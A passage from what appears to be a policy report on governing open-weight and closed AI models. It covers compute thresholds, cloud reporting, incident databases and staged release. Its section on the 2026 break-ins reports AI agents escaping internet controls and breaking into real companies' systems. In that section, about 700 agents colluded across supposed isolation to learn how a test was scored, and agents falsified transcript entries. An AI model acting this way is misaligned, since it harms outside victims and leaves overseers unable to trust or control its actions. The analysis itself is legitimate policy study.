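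In January 2025, DeepSeek openly trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with answers from R1. If an example averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter student on one pass through the set would take 6 × 70 billion × 4 billion, or about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, which is roughly 1/60,000 of 10²⁶. The student's pretraining was expensive, but Meta had already paid for it and published the weights.

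Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute a developer spends on the student is a poor measure of its ability when much of that ability came from compute spent on the teacher. Regulators could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 similarly covered models distilled from frontier models, but only if the compute for the student cost more than $5 million. In the DeepSeek example, that compute would cost under $100,000 even with twenty passes through the data.

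A provider that holds the teacher model has a better chance of noticing distillation, because it can look for accounts that send unusual numbers of systematic questions. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wants governments to create channels through which large developers report such attempts to an agency and to each other. According to Tech Policy Press, some American officials went further and suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones.

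Reports of distillation attempts depend on the provider's logs, so they work only when the teacher model is closed. A developer that downloads an open-weight teacher can run it on private machines indefinitely, often with the original developer's permission.

### Other places to draw the line

The simplest fix is to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold on its own as algorithms and hardware improve. Starting in January 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether the state's definitions need changing. Anthropic's framework also calls for a yearly review.

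Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it marks the compute at which a certain dangerous ability appears, it should fall about sixfold a year, from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 1.7 × 10²⁵ and then 2.8 × 10²⁴. A threshold meant to identify the leading companies should track the compute they use, which has mostly meant raising it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wants the second kind. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objects that 10²⁵ is about one-hundredth of the compute used for the leading models and would burden smaller developers. He had warned in October that the draft federal bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

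Sacks made the 100-fold comparison on 30 November. Four days later, Kaplan gave a figure that implied most of the year's Claude models were less than tenfold above 10²⁵. Sacks's argument about cost is stronger, because many startups could afford a run that needs $7 million to $14 million of rented computing power, and a falling threshold would soon cover university laboratories. In the centralized world, regulators could accept that, since few of these smaller developers would be near the frontier and a short form might be enough for the rest. In the open-weight world, a threshold low enough to cover every dangerous run would produce more reports than any agency could read.

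#### Spending

Anthropic's framework would exempt small developers by adding a financial condition. Its obligations would apply only to a developer that trains models above 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The largest companies easily exceed the financial thresholds. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

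Money is easier to audit than computing operations, and better algorithms erode a spending threshold less directly than a threshold on operations. But the second condition excludes the developers that matter most in an open-weight world. A company that gives its model away may earn little from it, and a group that builds on downloaded weights or distils a stronger model can do dangerous work for far less than $1 billion.

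#### Ability

Regulators could instead measure a model's capabilities, which are what they care about. Anthropic's framework says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. But capabilities are measured after most of the training is done, so the government would lose the early warning that a compute threshold provides.

Pretraining loss might offer a compromise. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model, and developers can track it during training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He considers loss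 an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a limit based on it needs support from other measures. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning, which gives them much of their skill at solving scientific problems and writing code.

A reporting law with a capability threshold has one clear advantage in the open-weight world. Anyone can test a model once its weights are public, so an outside laboratory could show that the developer should have reported it. If the law uses a compute threshold instead, the laboratory has to estimate the number of training operations, because the weights file does not show it, and such estimates have just proved unreliable.

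#### Compute for running models

Training thresholds also don't cover most of what companies do with their chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million, so Anthropic's spending in one quarter would pay for about seventy such runs. The money not spent on training runs goes to experiments, serving customers and the company's own use of its models. A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer or running many copies at once, and neither adds to the operations counted for training.

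In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide all their compute, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustrative disclosure, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that detect misuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. A government could then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, which they think is probably not enough by itself.

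Reporting would be based on a log of every job, which Dean and Larsen (2026) describe on the proposal's website. Each entry would record the type of work, the user, the chips, the model and the chip-hours. They concede that the basic version couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have strong reasons to mislabel research. With further measures, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information voluntarily. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public three metrics, including how the company allocates its compute.

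Disclosure of this kind suits the centralized world better than any training threshold does. It would show a surge in a company's internal research even if no single run were large, and would cover models that the company never releases. But it depends on having few companies to audit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Auditing those five would miss most of the world's AI chips. Many of those chips surely do ordinary commercial work, but a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 2,500 H100s for two to four months.

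### Renting chips across borders

Cloud companies sit between the chips and the people who use them, which makes them useful to regulators in both an open-weight world and a centralized one. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53. The sponsor of SB 1047 still criticises that choice in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

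The June 2026 export order against Anthropic covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. As Khawam recounts, Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off for everyone. With reliable records of its users' nationalities, it could have cut off only the people the order covered.

Since 19 November 2026, American rules have also covered the renting of chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Advanced AI chips now need an export licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. A data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, now has a reason to find out who is behind a large order, because its supply of chips may depend on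 who the customer is.

The rule affects the training of new models and large commercial services. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would widen the capability gap. By Raschka's method, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models at its release. If its successor took a year and no other open-weight model overtook it in that time, K3.1 Pro would be 429 days behind when the successor came out.

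The rule doesn't cover Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's, or customers who are not Chinese, however dangerous their plans. A Chinese company might avoid it by renting through a foreign front, or by spreading its orders over so many data centres that none supplies a significant amount. It also doesn't reach smuggled chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the $160 million worth of chips in the smuggling case that American prosecutors broke up would be about 5,300 chips. That many H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁵ operations in under two months. Above all, the rule has no effect on weights already published, which people outside China can run on any chips they like.

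### What cloud companies can still see

Cloud reporting remains somewhat useful even after the best open-weight models are released, because those models are so large. Most people who want their own copy of Kimi K3 have to rent the eighteen or more H100s needed to run it. The cloud company then has a record of their name, payment and use, and can end the rental.

Rules designed for training runs would miss nearly all of these customers, though. If someone rents 24 H100s for a month to run K3, at a cost of about $35,000, and the chips run at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 5 × 10²² operations. That is about 1/2,000 of the 10²⁶ threshold, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent on that scale. To notice a dangerous customer among them, a cloud company would have to verify identities for much smaller orders and respond to complaints about what its machines were doing. Many harmless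 customers would lose some privacy as a result.

Larger operations are easier to notice. A criminal group that wants to run a thousand copies of K3 at once to search for software flaws needs about 24,000 chips if each copy has its own set, and fewer if the copies share. Few people can rent that many chips without a cloud company knowing who they are. Fine-tuning a model this large usually takes more memory than running it, so the first person to remove its safeguards may well have to rent a cluster too, although everyone else can then download the result.

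A well-funded attacker can avoid cloud reporting by buying servers, using stolen accounts or going to a country that requires no checks. For everyone else, reporting is useful for as long as an ability needs a data centre. If models that fit on a gaming PC stay about a year behind the best systems, customer checks can restrict access to each new ability for roughly that long.

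## Incident databases and incident reporting

An incident report comes after a model has caused harm or nearly has, whereas a compute report tells a government about a model before it exists. The purpose of an incident report is to prevent a repeat. Incident reporting is usually compared to aviation, where investigators identify a failed part, the manufacturer redesigns it, and regulators make every airline fit the new one. The provider of a closed model can make a similar fix for every user overnight. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, so in an open-weight world the value of a report depends on what else people can do with it.

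### How an entry comes to exist

"Incident reporting" can mean a public database compiled from the news, a legal duty on developers, or a confidential scheme for near misses.

| System | Who starts an entry | Time limit | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who submits a press report, or an editor who finds one | None | Numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software that groups news articles | None | About 17,600 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 |
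| EU duty | Developer of a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | Not published |
| California's SB 53 | Developer, or a member of the public | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | First yearly summary due in 2027 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilot, controller or other witness | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalties | Over two million reports since 1976 |

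#### Databases built from the news

In the AI Incident Database, an editor decides whether a submitted article describes a new incident, which gets its own number, or adds to one already listed. The time between an event and its entry varies widely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates this work. Its monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor counts both incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. In mid-September, one of the newest entries on its published list was a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats. Including such entries helps explain why the monitor's total is about ten times the database's.

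MIT's tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026), so it isn't an independent third count.

An incident entry based on news reports can be no more accurate or complete than the reports available when it was written. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, has an AI-written summary that describes break-ins at three organisations and gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and said its models' behaviour was also at fault.

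#### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which most large Western developers have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Tse and colleagues note that the reporting duty, like the duty to evaluate, covers openly licensed models.

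California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The narrow definition covers only tampering with weights, theft of weights, or loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. As Pho reported, the law didn't cover the first AI break-ins of 2026. New York's law will set a limit of 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

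All these reporting periods start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. A closed provider might find out from its own logs, but the developer of a downloaded model may never find out. In that case the reporting period never starts, even though the law applies to the developer.

#### Confidential reports of near misses

Pilots have little reason to disclose their own mistakes, so the US aviation regulator pays NASA, the space agency, to collect reports of them. A pilot who files within ten days is normally protected from a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, publish the report in a searchable database, and alert the regulator or the manufacturer to urgent hazards. The regulator learns about near misses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

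AI has no central equivalent. Several large developers have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but hospitals, banks and independent researchers don't take part.

### From harm to correction

An incident report can prevent harm only if someone notices the harm, traces it to a model and reports it, and a correction then reaches the systems in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners where this process fails. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

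The practitioners said that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage, so harm that no journalist writes about goes uncounted. They also said that developers often don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy them monitor use and report back, and that employees use AI services on personal accounts their employers can't see. Workshop participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and some had no plan for handling the anomalies they detected. According to the literature, "AI incident" has no settled definition, each database has its own criteria, and no central body receives reports.

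Rao and colleagues collected opinions, not measurements, and covered incident monitoring only briefly. Many of the obstacles to reporting have nothing to do with open weights. A company that deploys a closed model may hide as much from the developer as one that deploys a downloaded model. Reporting is therefore imperfect in the centralized world too, and the value it loses in the open-weight world should be measured against that imperfect system, not against aviation's.

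### One fraud in two worlds

Suppose a gang uses a language model to impersonate suppliers. The model emails companies' accounts departments in each supplier's usual style, answers their questions, and asks them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. Over two months, 400 companies receive these emails and 20 pay.

Victims discover the fraud in the same way in both worlds. About 45 days after the payment was due, the real supplier asks where its money is, and the company calls its bank and the police. Nothing in the emails proves that a model wrote them. Some victims will assume that a person did, and those frauds never enter any AI incident database. Such gaps are common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented as a type of harm, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they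 are is still limited.

In the centralized world, the police can send the emails to each of the few providers and ask them to search their records. The provider that finds a match can identify the account and see all 400 drafts, including those to companies that haven't paid yet. But if the provider deletes its records after 30 days, a victim who notices after 45 is too late. The records may also contain personal data that the provider can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing the records, as Rao and colleagues point out.

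In the open-weight world, the gang runs a downloaded copy, so the developer has no records to search. Someone else may also have fine-tuned that copy and posted it under a new name, so even a correct guess about the original model might not explain how the copy behaved. Investigators can still trace the money, the email accounts and, if the gang rented one, the server.

Once the closed provider knows about the fraud, it has to decide whether to report it. A fraud of a few million dollars is far below California's reporting threshold. In Europe it might count as serious harm to property, which must be reported within 15 days, though the provider could argue that it doesn't. In the open-weight world, the developer doesn't know about the fraud, so it has nothing to report. Victims, banks, security firms and hosting companies can report what they saw, but each saw only part of it.

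The last step differs most. The closed provider can shut the gang's accounts and block similar requests from every customer the same day, although the gang may open new accounts or switch to a downloaded model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a version that refuses such requests, but the gang has no reason to install it. The remaining options are to freeze the receiving bank account, block the senders' addresses and warn accounts departments to phone a supplier before changing its payment details. These measures don't require knowing which model wrote the emails, and they work equally well in both worlds.

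### How investigators have identified open-weight models

In documented cases of harm, investigators have mostly identified an open-weight model by finding its name on something they had captured or seized.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware that attackers had emailed to government officials. The malware used a language model to write its commands as it ran. Its code named the model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the service it used to reach the model, run by the download site Hugging Face. Because the attackers used a host instead of running the model themselves, a company could close the accounts involved.

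In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing sexual abuse images of children. Instagram had reported his account, and investigators then searched his laptop and found evidence that he had used Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights. The model's developer did not help identify him and had no way to do so.

A third case shows how easily an entry can be wrong. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, which used a local copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. ESET had correctly identified the model from the code, but researchers at New York University soon explained that the program was their own experiment and had not been used to attack anyone. A count of harm from open-weight models based on headlines would have wrongly included it as an attack.

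A closed provider can sometimes detect the use of an open model from its own logs. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to help write and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama, an open model. OpenAI could see this only because the operators had used ChatGPT to work on the tool.

These cases don't show how often criminals use open-weight models, because they include only those in which someone left the model's name where it could be found. Tse and colleagues describe techniques that don't require the name. Investigators can infer which base model a variant descends from, or developers can mark the weights so that a modified copy remains recognisable. A determined person can defeat both techniques, and both work best when the investigator has a copy of the variant, whereas a fraud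 victim has only the emails. Watermarks in the output would help the victim more, but anyone who controls the weights can remove them.

### The break-ins of 2026

The best evidence of how useful a central provider's records are comes from several cases in which models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. These were testing accidents rather than crimes by customers, so they are better evidence about reconstructing a model's actions than about catching a fraudster.

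#### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face detected an intrusion in mid-July and disclosed it on the 16th. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack from end to end. The company recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but couldn't tell which model was behind them, or even whether it was an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed.

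Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the log with closed models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The investigators switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. In a fully centralized world, a victim would have needed a provider's permission to run the same analysis. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders freer access.

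OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI and Hugging Face had made the connection a day earlier by comparing records, according to a later OpenAI technical report. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on a private machine, Hugging Face would have had only its own evidence.

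OpenAI had held relevant records for weeks without recognising what they meant. By 26 May, agents in training had bypassed internet access controls, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, and the evaluations resumed two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

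OpenAI eventually stopped the evaluation, shut down the model family and locked away the weights, a correction that only a central holder can make. But it missed one little-used version, which it found and shut down on 29 July, six days after reporting that all work with these models had stopped.

#### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

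In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. They included a January break-in that an earlier review had missed. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious.

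| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Developer identified its model | Developer's public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic | August | 9 September |

Both companies went public within days or weeks of recognising their incidents. Nearly all the delay came before that, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened it. Under a five-day limit like the one in Europe's code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report, eight weeks after its staff first noticed agents reaching the internet, and would have met that deadline comfortably. The January case went unrecognised for about seven months, during which no deadline would have started. A duty to search old records after another company reports an incident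 would have addressed this delay more directly than a shorter deadline.

The sequence is also the clearest evidence that incident reports can work. One company's disclosure led a second company to check its records within two days, find break-ins that at least two victims had missed, and stop all its hacking evaluations. This did not require a regulator or a database, but it depended on the second company having the records and choosing to check them.

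### Who tells the story

Both companies' first accounts needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its models had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. A developer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know the agents' motive, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed it.

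Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told they were in a simulation. By September it had revised that view, after staff reran the models from midway through the transcripts with stronger evidence that the targets were real. In the most worrying case, the model usually continued. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

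Reruns like these need both the model and the transcript. A closed provider has both, and outsiders have neither unless the provider gives them access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but only the person who ran it has the transcript.

Early reports are therefore likely to contain some errors, and a law that punished every error would encourage companies to delay reporting. Europe's sequence of a quick first report, regular updates and a final account suits how these investigations unfolded.

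#### The terms of an outside investigation

METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They read about 1,300 transcripts and estimated that these covered a little over 90% of what the agents had done on their main message board during the attack. OpenAI set the review period, which excluded the training incidents in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR also had no mandate to examine how OpenAI handled the incident, the part the company had most reason to keep private.

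OpenAI could remove any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR also says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its findings. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

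The records also had weaknesses. Agents had falsified at least one entry in about 7% of the transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. Every example METR found was a small, obvious experiment, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably.

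METR has since called for investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation closer to this kind. It would run for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for staff to share confidential information.

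#### Reasons to stay silent

A provider that reports an incident risks lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and the public. Hugging Face had already published its own account when OpenAI made its announcement, and the two companies' records matched, so silence would have been risky. Even so, three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing for more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date.

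Anthropic's case is more encouraging, because two of its victims hadn't noticed and it could probably have kept quiet. But it may have expected the incidents to become public anyway, and it could present them as milder than OpenAI's. Nobody can tell how many companies found something in their records and said nothing, or decided not to search.

Outside testers can report incidents that developers might not disclose. On 4 August the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during AISI's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic had no control over whether that incident became public. Outside witnesses are especially valuable in the centralized world, where a handful of companies hold nearly all the evidence.

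### Why the counts can't be compared

The number of incidents in a database depends on more than the number that happened:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share traced to a model × share reported

Suppose that criminals commit 1,000 frauds with closed models and 1,000 with open-weight ones, and that victims notice 60% of each. Investigators can use providers' logs to trace half of the noticed frauds that used closed models, but they can trace only 5% of those that used open-weight ones. If 40% of traced cases are reported, the database will contain 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 120 frauds with closed models and 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 12 with open-weight ones. Although the harm is the same in this example, a reader would conclude that closed models are ten times as dangerous.

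Now suppose that half of the criminals using closed models switch to downloaded copies. The database will show 60 frauds with closed models and 18 with open-weight ones. The recorded total falls by 41%, from 132 to 78, even though the actual amount of fraud hasn't dropped.

Dividing incident counts by use doesn't solve the problem. Closed providers know how many requests they serve, but nobody knows how many requests people send to models on their own machines. Download counts don't help much, since one copy may sit unused and another may run all day.

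Incident databases can also be biased the other way, undercounting incidents with closed models, if closed providers hide what they know. For misuse, the difference in what developers can see probably matters more than whether they disclose it, because the developer of a downloaded model can't see how it is used and so has nothing to hide or disclose. In the break-ins of 2026, the developers were also the users, so their honesty mattered more than what they could see.

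Comparisons over time have similar problems. The AI Incident Database added 109 incident numbers from February to April 2026, many of them for older cases found in a search of Balkan and other south-eastern European media (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). In the next three months it added 148, or 36% more. This later batch included a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo, and Atherton (2026) warns that such editorial work can produce pronounced clusters.

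The long-run trend is harder to dismiss. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the same database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. But by then many more people were using AI, and many more journalists were writing about it. The OECD's monitor shows incidents falling as a share of all AI news, though that share can fall while harm rises if other AI news grows faster. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, the database probably undercounts incidents, and editors keep adding to past years.

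A fairer comparison would start with the victims. Police could take a random sample of fraud cases in which they had seized the criminals' computers and record which model, if any, they found. The sample would still miss criminals who were never caught, but which cases were counted would no longer depend on a provider's logs.

### Reporting when nobody can recall the model

If the aim is to get the model corrected, reporting misuse is almost certainly less than half as valuable in the open-weight world as in the centralized one, because the misuse is harder to trace and the people responsible for it can ignore the correction.

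Accident reports keep much more of their value in an open-weight world. A hospital that runs a downloaded model knows which one it installed, has no reason to use a modified copy in secret, and wants the fix. A report that names the base model can also help many others, because hundreds of applications may be built on one popular model and share its flaw. Nobody can make those users install a fix, but they could at least learn from an incident database that one exists.

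Reports of misuse need different senders and recipients. Companies that rent out servers, companies that serve open-weight models to customers, and platforms that distribute the weights can all report the abuse they find. Tse and colleagues also suggest using abuse of closed services as a clue to what people are doing with downloaded models. That clue is weakest for the most careful criminals, who have the most reason to avoid closed services. A database entry should state where the model ran, how investigators identified it and how sure they are, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. Hugging Face's first disclosure was useful to other defenders even though the company couldn't name the model.

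Recipients need to know how seriously to take a report. Mengesha notes that nuclear operators share a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, and that international health rules require governments to escalate warning signs within fixed deadlines. A bank that received a fraud warning at an agreed level of severity could tighten its checks at once, before anyone knew whose model was involved.

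Confidential reporting of near misses might even work better in the open-weight world. A scheme like NASA's can keep pilots anonymous partly because there are so many of them. With only a few AI providers, people in the industry could tell which company had reported an unusual incident even if its name were removed. Thousands of organisations running similar downloaded models would be much harder to tell apart, though dates and details could still identify some of them. They would also benefit more from such a scheme, since none of them can see what has gone wrong on the others' machines.

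## Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and can stop between them. The aim is to find a problem while the model has fifty users instead of fifty million, because incident reports are most useful when few people are exposed to the fault.

In a staged closed release, the developer might start with selected customers and later sell access to everyone, but it never releases the weights. A staged weight release ends with the developer letting anyone download the weights.

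OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By that time, two Brown University researchers had published a replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The stages differed in model size rather than in who had access, and each was permanent because OpenAI published the weights every time.

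Later writers described a range of options between closed and open. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit Irene Solaiman with the idea of a gradient from fully closed models through hosted access to downloadable weights. They credit Toby Shevlane with "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface where the developer can monitor them and cut them off.

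A staged release reduces harm only if the developer learns something at each stage and is able and willing to refuse the next step. People who defend likely targets also have to use the time to prepare. The benefit is lost if someone else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, as the Brown researchers did.

### Releases with a date

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The company writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected late in training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, far above GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the delay kept a new ability from attackers for those two weeks.

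Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, as Tse and colleagues describe. Broader access and the API came next, and the weights came last. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious requests and restricted its sensitive exploit features to the vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified a delay publicly on safety grounds.

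Z.ai gave defenders some help. Working with security teams in China, it had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981, according to the news site news.baeke.info (2026). Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Two weeks was little time to act on these findings, though. Around the launch, Z.ai had published 53 of the flaws and was keeping 2,383 under embargo, which normally means the details stay secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. Some fixes may already have existed, but if none did, maintainers would have had to finish 170 a day to be ready for the release of the weights. After that, anyone could run the same model on the same code and find many of the same flaws. At the end of October, Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3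 to build the Firefox exploits described earlier, so a well-resourced software maker was still exposed two months after the weights came out.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after releasing the hosted model. Outsiders can learn something in that time, as the British and American test of K3 showed, but AISI didn't publish its results on K3.1 Pro until December, a month after Moonshot uploaded the weights.

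K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro all became available to download. This doesn't prove that their developers would have ignored a bad result, but a public release date makes it harder to withhold the weights, because customers plan around the date and a company that misses it has to explain why. Attackers can also read the announcement and wait for the weights.

### Releases with a condition

The American company Thinking Machines set out a policy without dates at the end of July 2026. In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, each stage has its own purpose:

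1. Selected defenders get to query the model early, so that they can find weaknesses and patch them.
2. Vetted defenders get to fine-tune it on the company's machines, so that they can build tools to detect and block attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers get to examine its internals, to learn how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it can become.
4. The public gets monitored access, which shows the company what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls come off.

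The company may go on to publish the weights, but that step isn't automatic. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might later publish a model it had held back, since defences may have improved by then. It has left the hardest questions for a later document: what evidence justifies moving on, what should stop the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It also hasn't yet had to make a difficult decision under the policy. It published the weights of its first two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after concluding that they were no more dangerous than open-weight models already available.

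DeepSeek published more definite rules on 3 December. The company now approves a model's hosted service and its weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model cleared for the website may still not be released for download. Staff compare each model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

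| Tier | Ability in a given area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
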